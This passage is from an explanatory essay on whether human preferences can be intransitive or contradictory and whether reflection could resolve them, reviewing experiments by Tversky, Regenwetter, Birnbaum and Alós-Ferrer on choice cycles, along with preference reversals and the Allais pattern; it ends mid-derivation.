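# Contradictory and intransitive human preferences, and whether reflection can resolve them

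## What is a contradiction in preferences, and what would count as resolving it?

Economists and decision theorists describe what a person wants by asking which of any two options she prefers. Standard theories of rational choice assume that her answers fit into a single ranking from best to worst. Sometimes they do not, and the best-known failure is a circle, in which she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Some writers treat such circles as mistakes that enough thought would remove, while others think a sensible person might keep them.

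Suppose a woman has three job offers. The bank (A) pays £60,000 for fairly interesting work and is 80 minutes from her flat. The council (B) pays £50,000 and is only 20 minutes away, but the work is dull. The museum (C) pays £40,000, is 45 minutes away and offers the most interesting work. Comparing the offers two at a time, she prefers the bank to the council because it pays more and the work is more interesting. She prefers the council to the museum because it pays more and is closer. And she prefers the museum to the bank because it is closer and the work is more interesting. None of these judgements is silly, but whichever job she accepts, she would rather have one of the others.

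### Rankings, gaps and cycles

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, meaning that they belong to someone and compare one thing with another. A person's *preference relation* lists, pair by pair, which option she prefers. She *strictly prefers* A to B if she rates A higher, and she is *indifferent* between them if she rates them as equally good. She *weakly prefers* A to B if she rates A at least as good as B, so weak preference includes both strict preference and indifference.

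A person's preferences are *complete* if, for any two options, she either ranks one above the other or rates them as equally good. If she does neither, her preferences have a *gap*. A gap is easy to mistake for indifference, because a person may shrug in both cases, but a small bonus often reveals the difference. If she rates two jobs as equally good, an extra £100 a year on one should tip her towards it, whereas if she cannot rank them, she may still hesitate.

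*Transitivity* is the condition that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The usual formal version applies to weak preference, so it constrains indifference too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a thousand cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each later cup with one more grain than the one before. A drinker who dislikes sugar cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent between them. She still prefers the first cup to the last, although transitivity would require her to be indifferent between those too.

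A *cycle* is a chain of preferences that returns to its start. Some authors let a cycle include indifferences as long as at least one link is strict, and by that definition the coffee cups form a very long cycle. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, use this wider definition and show that a complete preference relation contains a cycle exactly when it violates transitivity. An incomplete relation can violate transitivity without containing a cycle, as when someone prefers A to B and B to C but has no view about how A compares with C.

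Three options form three pairs. With no ties or gaps, each pair has two possible answers, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns.

| A or B? | B or C? | C or A? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | ranking A, B, C |
| A | C | A | ranking A, C, B |
| B | B | A | ranking B, A, C |
| B | B | C | ranking B, C, A |
| A | C | C | ranking C, A, B |
| B | C | C | ranking C, B, A |
| A | B | C | cycle: A over B, B over C, C over A |
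| B | C | A | cycle: A over C, C over B, B over A |

Six of the eight patterns are rankings and two are cycles, so a person who tossed a coin for each answer would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. If she can also answer "equally good", there are 27 patterns. Under Livson and Prokopenko's test, 13 are rankings, some with ties, and the other 14 contain a cycle in the wider sense.

### Four things that look alike

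Suppose we know only the woman's three answers: bank over council, council over museum, and museum over bank. At least four different things could explain them.

She may have made a slip. Perhaps her real ranking is bank, council, museum, and she ticked the wrong box in the last comparison. Most slips would go unnoticed. Had she made one between neighbours in her ranking, say the bank and the council, her answers would have formed another perfectly good ranking, though the wrong one. Only a mistake about her top and bottom options, or mistakes about both pairs of neighbours at once, will give a cycle. If she errs on each question independently one time in ten, she will produce a cycle about 9 per cent of the time. The remedy is to ask again, and her preferences need no revision at all. (With real subjects, researchers need many repeated choices and statistical tests to tell such noise from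 a cycle.)

Or she may have changed her mind between questions. On Monday she ranked the jobs bank, council, museum, and answered the first two questions on that basis. By Thursday she had spent an afternoon at the museum, her ranking had become museum, bank, council, and she answered the third. She did not contradict herself on either day, and the cycle appears only when the answers from both days are combined. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* collects evidence that such changes are real, from the effect of blood sugar on eating to outgrowing a childhood pleasure. In this case, the remedy is to date the answers and ask all three questions again in one sitting. If the change came from a new belief, such as one about the museum's prospects, she can also check whether the belief is true.

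The third possibility is that she cannot rank some of the options. She might prefer the bank to the council but be unable to compare the museum with either. If the form has no box for "don't know", she has to tick something, and she may well tick the council over the museum and the museum over the bank. Her answers then form a cycle, though only her choice of the bank over the council reflects a preference. Ribeiro (2023), in *Comparative Rationality*, lists incomplete preferences among the reasons why people's choices often fail the economist's usual test of whether a complete and transitive preference relation could explain them.

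What to do about a gap in a person's preferences depends on its source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps that she can close in exactly one way, which typically exist because she has not yet thought or learned enough, from gaps that she can close in several ways and gaps that she cannot close at all. Its examples of the last kind include choosing between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. More thought is the obvious remedy for the first kind. It may also produce an answer for the second, but it would be odd to say that she had discovered that answer. For the third, pressing her to answer only produces data that don't reflect a preference she holds.

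The last possibility is a settled cycle. She is rested, has the right figures, answers all three questions within a minute and stands by every answer. Asking her again or waiting would not help. If one accepts transitivity as the standard, this is the only one of the four cases in which her preferences themselves contradict one another. A remedy would have to change the preferences, the description of the options or the standard.

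### How consistent reasons add up to a cycle

A settled cycle need not come from muddle. Each of the woman's three criteria, taken alone, ranks the jobs without any inconsistency:

| | Pay | Commute | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Middle | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

She gives the criteria equal weight and prefers whichever job wins on more of them. The bank beats the council on pay and interest, the council beats the museum on pay and commute, and the museum beats the bank on commute and interest, each by two to one.

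In *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences*, Nurmi builds the same table for a person comparing three universities on research, teaching and outside impact, and credits the idea to an older paper by Kenneth May. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) concluded that in many economic situations utility theory cannot represent people's actual preferences even approximately, because a utility scale requires transitivity. If the three columns represent voters instead of criteria, the table shows Condorcet's paradox, in which majority rule produces a cycle even though each voter's preferences are consistent.

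The cycle persists with unequal weights as long as each criterion carries less than half the total. If pay gets 40 per cent of the weight, commute 35 and interest 25, the bank still beats the council by 65 to 35, the council beats the museum by 75 to 25, and the museum beats the bank by 60 to 40. But the cycle does depend on her ignoring the size of the differences. If she marked every job out of ten for pay, commute and interest and added up the marks, the totals could not form a cycle, though people may not be able to produce such marks honestly.

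A cycle also requires the criteria to conflict in a particular way. There are six ways to rank three jobs on one criterion, so three criteria give 216 combinations, of which only 12 lead to a cycle. Cycles may be more common among the jobs people agonise over, because good pay often comes with a drawback, and a job that was best on every criterion would be an easy choice.

Another well-known example looks similar but has a different cause. The philosopher George Schumm imagined three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it, the chooser prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball. In each comparison, she finds the two boxes equally attractive in the other two colours. Her preferences are already intransitive within a single colour. She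 prefers the first red ball to the second, yet is indifferent between the second and the third and between the third and the first, as in the coffee-cup problem. Learning to see finer differences between the reds might resolve this, but it would not help the woman with the job offers, whose judgements about pay, commute and interest are each consistent.

Combining several criteria into one preference can go wrong even with only two options. Nurmi describes a voter who compares two candidates, X and Y, by five criteria on each of three issues. By three of the five criteria, X is better on most issues, so X wins if the voter counts criterion by criterion. But on every issue, Y is better by most of the criteria, so Y wins if the voter counts issue by issue. Nurmi concludes that the voter has no preference between the candidates and counts this as a failure of completeness. One could equally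 say that the voter has not chosen between two methods of counting, and might do so after further thought.

### What resolving could mean

A *resolution* is a set of preferences without contradictions that a person adopts in place of a contradictory set. The simplest way to reach one is to reverse a preference, and reversing any one of the woman's three answers produces a ranking. If she reverses her preference for museum over bank, the ranking is bank, council, museum, which is the order of pay. Reversing bank over council gives the order of commute, and reversing council over museum gives the order of interest. Logic requires her to change at least one preference but doesn't determine which. She can, however, examine her reasons for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) distinguishes preferences that merely reflect a person's tastes from those that she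 can justify by reasons, and she would have far fewer reasons to examine if the cycle were among three flavours of ice cream.

She might instead describe the options more finely. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dinner guest named Erna politely declines an apple when it is the last fruit in the basket, but takes the apple when there is also an orange. Her choices no longer look inconsistent once "an apple" and "the last piece of fruit" are treated as different options. In the same way, the museum job may mean something special to the woman when taking it means giving up a banker's salary, and she may care about that. But if every job counts as a new option each time its rival changes, her three comparisons involve six options, no two comparisons share an option, and no one could ever have a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences*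 records a defence of the consistency conditions, that they were meant only for cases where a change in the menu does not alter what the chooser knows about how desirable the options are. It also expresses doubt that anyone can identify those cases without relying on criteria of the same type as the conditions themselves.

A more modest course is to leave a gap by withdrawing museum over bank and putting nothing in its place. Strictly speaking, she still violates transitivity, since bank over council and council over museum commit her to bank over museum. To make her preferences fully transitive while leaving gaps, she would have to give up two of the three. Bradley argues in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* that rationality does not require completeness, and therefore does not require transitivity, and that a weaker condition named after the economist Kotaro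 Suzumura is enough. This condition forbids any chain of weak preferences that returns to its starting point and includes a strict preference, so she can satisfy it by dropping just one of her three preferences.

Finally, she could decide that the cycle is acceptable. This is not a resolution in the sense just defined, because she denies that she needs one. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, argues that transitivity constrains rational preference only in some cases, and Veit, in *Rationality and Intransitivity*, denies that there is a single true theory of rationality that could settle the matter. A long tradition, strongest in economics, holds that rational preferences must always be transitive. Even if she sides with Baumann, she still has to answer three letters, and her preferences don't determine which offer to accept.

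Two questions underlie all four courses. The first is whether reflection would give her a consistent answer. *Idealised reflection* is the thinking she would do with full information, clear reasoning and enough time. Many philosophers hope it would lead her to reflective equilibrium, a state in which her particular judgements and general principles agree. But it might leave her preferences unchanged, or produce a different ranking depending on which criterion she considered first. The second question is whether the answer would have authority over her current preferences, both for her and for anyone who has to choose on her behalf. Consistency alone cannot give it that authority, since she could get a consistent ranking by picking one of the six at random.

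## Do people have intransitive preferences?

Whether reflection can remove settled cycles matters only if people have them. An apparent cycle may be a mistake, a change of mind, or a choice forced on someone with no preference. Psychologists and economists have tried to distinguish settled cycles from these cases since the 1950s, mostly by asking people to choose between small gambles.

The idea behind the job-offer table comes from May's 1954 paper, which included an experiment. Participants chose between pairs of hypothetical marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth, and their pooled choices formed a cycle. Pooled choices can form a cycle even if no individual's choices do, as in Condorcet's paradox. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) credits the psychologist Amos Tversky with the first evidence of cycles in individuals.

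### Tversky's experiment

Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) used five lotteries, each offering a chance to win a single prize and otherwise nothing. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reprints them along with some of the choices. The riskiest lottery paid $5.00 with a probability of 7/24. The others paid $4.75 at 8/24, $4.50 at 9/24, $4.25 at 10/24 and $4.00 at 11/24. Each step down the list lowers the prize by 25 cents and raises the chance of winning by about four percentage points.

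Tversky first had 18 students choose three times between each pair of neighbouring lotteries and three times between the two at the ends of the list. They knew they would play one of their chosen lotteries for real and that this would be their only payment. He invited back the eight who tended to choose the larger prize when the lotteries were neighbours but the better chance of winning when they were at opposite ends. Over five weekly sessions, these eight chose 20 times from each of the ten possible pairs, with other lotteries mixed in.

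People who are asked the same question many times do not always give the same answer, so Tversky took a student to prefer A to B if the student chose A more than half the time. He tested a probabilistic version of transitivity, called *weak stochastic transitivity*: if someone chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, then they choose A over C at least half the time. By his test, five of the eight students violated this condition.

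One of the five made the following choices:

| Steps apart on the list | How often the student chose the larger prize | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75, 85, 80 and 85 per cent | 81 per cent |
| 2 | 70, 65 and 60 per cent | 65 per cent |
| 3 | 45 and 40 per cent | 43 per cent |
| 4 | 15 per cent | 15 per cent |

This student chose each lottery over the next one on the list more than half the time, but chose the last over the first in 17 of 20 trials.

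Tversky picked the eight participants because they had shown signs of a cycle, so five out of eight is not an estimate of how common such cycles are. He never tested the other ten. If none of them would have produced a cycle, the figure would be five out of 18.

### A rule that produces cycles

Tversky suggested that people might end up with intransitive preferences by following a simple rule. They first compare the chances of winning. If these differ by more than a certain threshold, they take the better chance, and if not, they take the larger prize. He called the rule a *lexicographic semiorder*. It is lexicographic because the person considers one attribute before the other, as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before their second, and a semiorder because differences below the threshold do not count.

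Kalenscher and colleagues used a similar set of lotteries in *Neural Signatures of Intransitive Preferences* (2010):

| Prize | Probability of winning |
|---|---|
| $500 | 0.29 |
| $475 | 0.32 |
| $450 | 0.35 |
| $425 | 0.38 |
| $400 | 0.41 |

Suppose a person ignores any difference in probability below 0.05. Neighbouring lotteries differ in probability by 0.03, so she chooses the larger prize, preferring $500 to $475 and $475 to $450. But the $500 and $450 lotteries differ by 0.06, so she chooses the higher probability and prefers $450 to $500, which completes a cycle. The second, third and fourth lotteries also form a cycle, as do the last three. If her threshold were 0.07, five of the ten possible trios would form cycles.

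She can apply this rule without error, and each application looks reasonable because three percentage points seems too small a difference to matter. But the small differences she ignores one at a time add up to one that she does not ignore. Unlike the drinker in the coffee-cup example, who couldn't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, she can read both numbers but sets one of them aside.

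### Slips and changes of mind

In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne found an error in Tversky's statistical test. With a corrected test, they could establish a violation of weak stochastic transitivity in only one of his eight students. Their test was conservative, and Ranyard and colleagues, using more accurate methods, found violations in three. These results don't show that the other students had transitive preferences, because each student made only twenty choices per pair. Someone who picks a lottery 11 times out of 20 may prefer it or may be choosing at random.

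In 2011, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober raised a deeper objection in *Transitivity of Preferences*, arguing that a person can violate weak stochastic transitivity without ever having an intransitive preference. In their example, a doctoral student named Jim meets his adviser three times a week and offers her a choice between two of three places, the alumni centre (A), the business library (B) and the coffee shop (C). She chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. She picks whichever place is closer to where she has just been teaching, so her ranking is A, B, C on Mondays, B, C, A on Wednesdays, and C, A, B on Fridays. Jim begins to doubt her rationality, but she has a ranking on any given day, like the woman who changed her mind about the museum job.

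Regenwetter and colleagues therefore proposed a different test, the *triangle inequality*. If p(a,b) stands for the proportion of times a person chooses A over B, the condition is

p(a,b) + p(b,c) − p(a,c) ≤ 1.

The condition holds for anyone who always has some ranking of A, B and C, even if the ranking changes from day to day. If she ranks A above B on 90 days out of 100 and B above C on 90 days out of 100, the exceptions cover at most 20 days. On at least 80 days, then, she ranks A above B and B above C, and so also A above C. If she chose A over C on only 70 days, she must have had a cycle on at least ten days. Jim's adviser just meets the condition, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1.

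Regenwetter and colleagues applied the test to many sets of human and animal choices, including several from experiments designed to provoke cycles. They found violations no more often than the roughly 5 per cent expected by chance, and concluded that preferences appear to be generally transitive.

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum replied that the triangle inequality doesn't allow for mistakes. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues make a similar point with an example. A person ranks A above B above C and never changes her mind, but she makes a mistake 5 per cent of the time when comparing A with B or B with C, and 25 per cent of the time when comparing A with C. She violates the triangle inequality because 0.95 + 0.95 − 0.75 = 1.15, which is more than 1.

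| Person | A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches between three rankings | 67% | 67% | 33% | violated | satisfied |
| Has one ranking and makes slips | 95% | 95% | 75% | satisfied | violated |

Regenwetter and his coauthors contrast Jim's adviser with a colleague whose figures are 90, 90 and 70 per cent. Neither person has a cycle, and each fails one of the tests. Regenwetter and his coauthors say that only the colleague's rationality is open to question, but the colleague could also have one fixed ranking and make mistakes 10, 10 and 30 per cent of the time.

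Birnbaum himself estimates how often people make mistakes by asking them the same question more than once in a session. He assumes that a person's true preferences, which may be intransitive, can change between sessions but not within one. If she answers the same question differently in one session, one of the answers must be a mistake. When she makes mistakes with probability *e*, her two answers will disagree with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*), so disagreement on 18 per cent of repeated questions suggests an error rate of 10 per cent. At that rate, a person whose true preferences are transitive will occasionally produce a cycle by mistake, but she will produce the same cycle twice in a row less than 1 per cent of the time. People who repeat the same cycle more often than that are probably not doing so by mistake.

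Birnbaum applied his method to an experiment by Butler and Pogrebna (2018), who modelled their lotteries on nontransitive dice. Take three lotteries with equally likely prizes, where the first pays 2, 4 or 9, the second pays 1, 6 or 8, and the third pays 3, 5 or 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with a probability of five in nine. Anyone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay the higher prize will therefore choose in a cycle. Butler and Pogrebna reported many cycles. Birnbaum still found significant violations of transitivity after allowing for errors, although not of the kind that their explanation required. In a later paper, he classified most of the participants as transitive but found that 7 out of 22 had intransitive preferences at least part of the time. His estimates depend on preferences staying the same for a whole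 session, so if someone switches between two rankings during a session, his method will count the switching as error.

### Weighing or ignoring differences

Ranyard and colleagues reexamined Tversky's experiment and four replications to see which of two models best explains the choices. In the *difference threshold* model, which includes Tversky's rule and allows for some randomness, a person favours the larger prize at one constant rate when the lotteries are close together on the list, and at another constant rate when they are further apart. In the *additive difference* model, she weighs the advantage in prize money against the disadvantage in probability, even when they are small, and the balance shifts gradually as the lotteries get further apart.

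For the student in the table above, the best additive version puts the net advantage of the larger prize at 2.52 − 0.98*d*, where *d* is the number of steps between the lotteries. This is positive for one or two steps and negative for three or four, so the student's preferences cycle. Under a standard conversion into probabilities, the student should choose the larger prize 82, 64, 40 and 20 per cent of the time at one, two, three and four steps. The actual averages were 81, 65, 43 and 15. The best threshold version gives 74 per cent for anything up to two steps and 33 per cent beyond that, which misses the steady decline.

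The five studies had 116 participants. Ranyard and colleagues sorted them by best-fitting model, once with conventional significance tests and once with Bayesian methods, which compare how strongly the data support each model:

| Best-fitting model | Conventional tests | Bayesian methods |
|---|---|---|
| Additive difference, with cycles | 23 (20%) | 31 (27%) |
| Difference threshold, with cycles | 2 (2%) | 4 (3%) |
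| Either of these, too close to call | 9 (8%) | 6 (5%) |
| A model without cycles | 35 (30%) | 40 (34%) |
| None of these models | 21 (18%) | 9 (8%) |
| No data from the main experiment | 26 (22%) | 26 (22%) |

The last row consists of people whom Tversky and another experimenter, Montgomery, had screened out. Without those two studies, a model with cycles fits best for 24 of the remaining 77 participants (31 per cent) by the conventional tests and 31 (40 per cent) by the Bayesian ones.

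A good fit alone would not settle the dispute, because for four of Tversky's eight students the conventional tests could reject neither a model with cycles nor one without. It is more persuasive that Ranyard and colleagues could use people's other choices to predict who would violate weak stochastic transitivity, since random slips would not recur in the same people. In four of the studies, they picked out 29 likely violators this way. By the conventional tests, a model with cycles fitted 19 of them best, compared with only four of 31 people they had not picked out.

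The success of the additive model suggests that most of the participants with cycles had already taken small differences in probability into account, so prompting them to reflect on those differences may not resolve the cycles. Ranyard and colleagues do not claim that their version of the model will work for other lotteries.

### What response times add

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues approached the problem of noise differently, by looking at how long each choice took. It is well established in psychology that people make more mistakes and take longer to decide when they value two options almost equally. A slow choice is therefore more likely to be a mistake than a fast one. If mistakes caused most cycles, most cycles should contain at least one slow choice.

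Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used data from two earlier experiments. Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro had asked 60 people to choose between 20 pairs of lotteries, 12 times in each of four conditions. Kalenscher and colleagues had asked 30 people in a brain scanner to choose 20 times between each of the ten possible pairs of the lotteries listed earlier. As a rough first check, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues called a comparison fast if a person's average time on it was below that person's median for all comparisons. In the Davis-Stober data, the average participant violated weak stochastic transitivity in about 20 of 95 possible cycles, and 54 per cent of those violations involved only fast choices. In the Kalenscher data, the average participant violated it in about 47 of 306 possible cycles, and 90 per cent of those violations involved only fast choices.

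Their main test is stricter. Pick any deadline and count only the choices that a person made before it. If she chose A at least as often as B before every possible deadline, and more often before some, the data reveal a strict preference for A. In symbols, the condition is

p(a,b) × F(a,b)(t) ≥ p(b,a) × F(b,a)(t) for every time t,

where F(a,b)(t) is the proportion of her choices of A over B that took no longer than t.

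The test assumes that the more strongly a person leans towards an option at a given moment, the faster she chooses it. If so, passing the test means that, for any strength of leaning, she leans that strongly towards A at least as often as towards B. Her average leaning must then be towards A. Average leanings cannot form a cycle if she is merely switching between rankings, each based on how much she values the options at the time, because the average advantage of A over B plus the average advantage of B over C then equals the average advantage of A over C.

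Jim's adviser shows how the test can avoid a false alarm. She chooses the alumni centre over the library two days out of three. But on Wednesdays the library is next door and the alumni centre is the furthest of the three places, so her choice of the library should be her quickest of the week. With a short enough deadline, the library would be the more frequent choice, and the test would not reveal a preference for the alumni centre.

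Two of Kalenscher's participants illustrate the difference. One chose the $400 lottery over the $425 one in 65 per cent of trials, $425 over $450 in 90 per cent, and $450 over $400 in 60 per cent. All three preferences passed the test, so Alós-Ferrer and colleagues count this as a genuine cycle. The other chose $500 over $475 in 55 per cent of trials, $475 over $450 in 80 per cent, and $450 over $500 in 60 per cent. The last preference failed the test, so they class this case as inconclusive.

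By this standard, 19 per cent of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity in the Davis-Stober data were genuine, as were 40 per cent of those in the Kalenscher data. These were very roughly 4 per cent of all possible cycles in the Davis-Stober data and 6 to 8 per cent in the Kalenscher data. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues treat their count as a minimum because the test often fails to reveal a preference either way. Among the possible cycles where it revealed every preference involved, 19 per cent were genuine in the Davis-Stober data and 14 per cent in the Kalenscher data.

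Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe this evidence as conclusive, and say that no model combining transitive preferences with noise could explain it. That is true only if their assumptions hold. Errors can follow almost any pattern but must average out to zero, and response times must reflect only strength of preference. Someone who always reads the prize first might pick the larger prize quickly out of habit, without caring much about it. Distraction is less of a worry because it usually slows people down, and because participants produced about as many genuine cycles in the first half of a session as in the second. The paper first circulated in 2022, and in September 2026 the economics index IDEAS still listed only working-paper versions.

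Even a genuine cycle in this sense may not be a considered judgement. Participants took about two seconds per choice in the Davis-Stober experiment when they had no time limit, and about one and a half in Kalenscher's. A fast choice is unlikely to be a slip, but two seconds leaves little time for reflection, and the participants may never have noticed that their choices formed a cycle. If they had noticed, they might or might not have withdrawn some of those choices.

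### Chains of small trade-offs

In the most frequent genuine cycles, people accept a trade in small steps but reject it when the steps are combined into one choice. In the Davis-Stober experiment, people often preferred a 10/24 chance of $21.62 to a 9/24 chance of $22.89, and an 11/24 chance of $20.35 to a 10/24 chance of $21.62. Each time, they gave up $1.27 of the prize for an extra 1/24 of probability. But when offered both steps at once, they preferred the 9/24 chance of $22.89 to the 11/24 chance of $20.35. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found this cycle in 28 of the 48 cases where their method could establish all three preferences. In Kalenscher's experiment, some common cycles ran in the opposite direction. People accepted three small cuts in probability for three small increases in the prize, but preferred the first gamble to the last when choosing directly between them.

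Tversky applied his rule with a threshold on probability, and in that form it explains the cycles in Kalenscher's data but not those in the Davis-Stober data. It would explain the Davis-Stober cycles if the threshold were on the prize instead, since people may have disregarded a difference of $1.27 but not one of $2.54. The additive difference model can produce both kinds of cycle. Whatever the mechanism, these people were willing to make a small trade several times but not to make the same trade in one large step.

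The size of the steps between prizes seems to matter. The Davis-Stober experiment also included lotteries whose prizes differed by $3.13 to $4.96, with the same steps in probability. None of the ten most frequent cycles came from that set.

### How common are cycles?

Counting cycles is a poor way to measure how inconsistent a person is. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine someone who ranks 102 options perfectly except for one reversed pair. If the options in that pair are two places apart in the ranking, she has a single cycle of three. If they are the top and bottom options, she has a hundred. It is more informative to count people, and by that measure the estimates from lottery experiments are fairly close together, with Birnbaum's 7 out of 22 at 32 per cent and the three unscreened studies in Ranyard and colleagues' analysis at between 31 and 40 per cent. (They come from a handful of experiments,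 and those who accept only the triangle inequality as a test would put the figure lower.)

Cycles also occur in choices that don't involve lotteries. In a second study, Tversky found them in choices between hypothetical job applicants who differed in intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues list later experiments in which people chose intransitively between sums of money at different dates, sound systems, flight plans and software packages. The evidence is weaker for hypothetical medical treatments and potential sexual partners. Neither age nor drunkenness seems to have much effect on how often people choose intransitively between lotteries. Honey bees, gray jays and túngara frogs have all made intransitive choices of food or mates, so such choices do not require much thought.

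*Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025) provides more indirect evidence. It tested all the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, in one experiment. Economists have spent decades studying violations of independence, the axiom that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery should not change their order. For the vast majority of subjects, these violations were small compared with departures from more basic requirements. But the paper groups completeness and transitivity together as "ordering", and compares independence with ordering "and/or" the requirement to prefer better chances of better prizes, so the result does not show how much of these departures was due to cycles.

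These figures don't measure how often cycles occur in ordinary life. Tversky designed his lotteries to provoke them, and later researchers copied the design. The stakes were also tiny. Kalenscher's participants received one euro for every hundred dollars they won, and only one of their choices counted. On average, the best of the five lotteries was worth 19 cents more than the worst, so participants had little reason to think hard.

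Forced choices also make it hard to rule out gaps in people's preferences. Tversky's students had to pick a lottery every time, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that a person either ranks any two options or is indifferent between them. Someone who cannot compare two lotteries would probably hesitate, which counts against gaps as an explanation for cycles of fast choices. But she might also have a quick rule for such cases.

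Extending these results to people's values is harder still. The pattern of small trade-offs could well carry over. A woman might agree six times in a row to commute ten more minutes for another £2,000 a year, yet refuse an extra hour for £12,000. But she would have more than two seconds to decide and much more to lose. Showing that her cycle was genuine would also be much harder. Researchers can offer someone the same pair of lotteries 20 times because, with enough other gambles in between, she may not recognise it. If they asked her 20 times whether she would rather work at the bank or the museum, she would remember her earlier answers.

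## In what other ways do people's preferences conflict?

A cycle needs at least three options, but people can contradict themselves with only two. They may choose one and put a higher price on the other, or change their choice when the options are described differently or the date gets closer. Economists have also found pairs of choices that contain no cycle but still break the rules of expected utility theory.

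### Choosing and pricing

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered students pairs of bets like this one. The first bet gives a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The second gives a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. On average they pay almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. Psychologists call the first the P bet, because it has the higher probability of winning, and the second the $ bet, because it has the larger prize.

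In the first experiment, 173 students chose one bet from each of six pairs. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. They chose the P bet about half the time, but in 42.5 per cent of all cases they chose the P bet and then put a higher price on the $ bet. They made the opposite reversal in only 3 per cent of cases. Students who reversed had rated their preferences as just as strong as other students had rated theirs, so indifference does not explain the reversals.

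Participants in that experiment did not play for money. In a later one, 14 students did, and they heard their earlier answers before giving final ones. They still made the common reversal in 32 per cent of cases and the opposite one in 5 per cent. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, set out to discredit the finding as applied to economics. They used stronger incentives and stricter controls, but the reversals persisted. Later researchers found that trading in markets can reduce them.

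Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually by too little. The $16 prize therefore raises the price people put on the $ bet, but they have no such starting point when they choose between the two bets. One student said his view of the $ bet changed when he saw it alone "because it wasn't being compared with something."

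She would rather play the P bet, but she judges the $ bet to be worth more to her. She is unlikely to notice this conflict unaided, because she makes the two judgements at different times and never has to compare her prices for the bets. Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed an interview in which a student said he was satisfied with all his answers. He did not notice that he had put the higher price on the bet he had rejected until Lichtenstein pointed it out.

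A reversal could also come from a cycle. Suppose a woman prefers the $ bet to $3.80 in cash, the cash to the P bet, and the P bet to the $ bet. She will price the $ bet above $3.80 and the P bet below it, and both prices will be accurate. To separate this case from mispricing, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, had people choose between each bet and a fixed sum of cash. They did the same with delayed payments, where people often chose the smaller, earlier payment but put a higher cash value on the larger, later one. Li and Loomes (2022), in *Revisiting the diagnosis of intertemporal preference reversals*, report the resulting shares. For someone who chose the P bet but priced it below the cash and the $ bet above it, the method works like this:

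| $ bet or cash? | P bet or cash? | Diagnosis | Share for bets | Share for delayed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $ bet | Cash | A cycle | At most 10% | About 15% |
| Cash | Cash | Overpriced the $ bet | Nearly two thirds | About 55% |
| Either | P bet | Underpriced the P bet, perhaps while overpricing the $ bet | About a quarter | About 30% |

Li and Loomes dispute these figures. The method works only if the fixed sum lies between a person's two prices, and it left out just under half of the reversals for bets and almost two thirds of those for delayed payments. It also cannot detect an overpriced P bet. If the woman's price for the P bet is too high but still below $3.80, she will take the cash, just as she would if the price were right.

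Li and Loomes ran their own experiment with two hypothetical payments, £1,600 in 18 months and £2,500 in five years. People chose four times between each payment and each of eleven cash sums, and Li and Loomes inferred the payments' cash values from these choices alone. Reversals were about as common as in 1990, but Li and Loomes traced them to substantial intransitivity as well as to overpricing of both payments. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) had used a similar method for bets in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* and found mostly transitive choices. The reversals largely disappeared when they inferred values from choices and came back when the same people named prices. Mispricing therefore seems to cause most reversals between bets, but the share caused by intransitivity is less certain for delayed payments.

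### The Allais pattern

Expected utility theory gives each prize a number, its utility, and values a lottery by multiplying each utility by its probability and adding up the results. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published pairs of choices that many people make and the theory forbids. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, give a small-stakes example. It is easiest to follow as a draw from 100 numbered tickets, with prizes in Swiss francs:

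| | Tickets 1–5 | Tickets 6–20 | Tickets 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, safer | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| First pair, riskier | 0 | 23 | 17 |
| Second pair, safer | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| Second pair, riskier | 0 | 23 | 0 |

Many people take the safer lottery in the first pair and the riskier one in the second. If *u* stands for utility, the first choice implies

u(17) > 0.05u(0) + 0.15u(23) + 0.80u(17).

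Subtracting 0.80u(17) from both sides leaves 0.20u(17) > 0.05u(0) + 0.15u(23). The second choice implies

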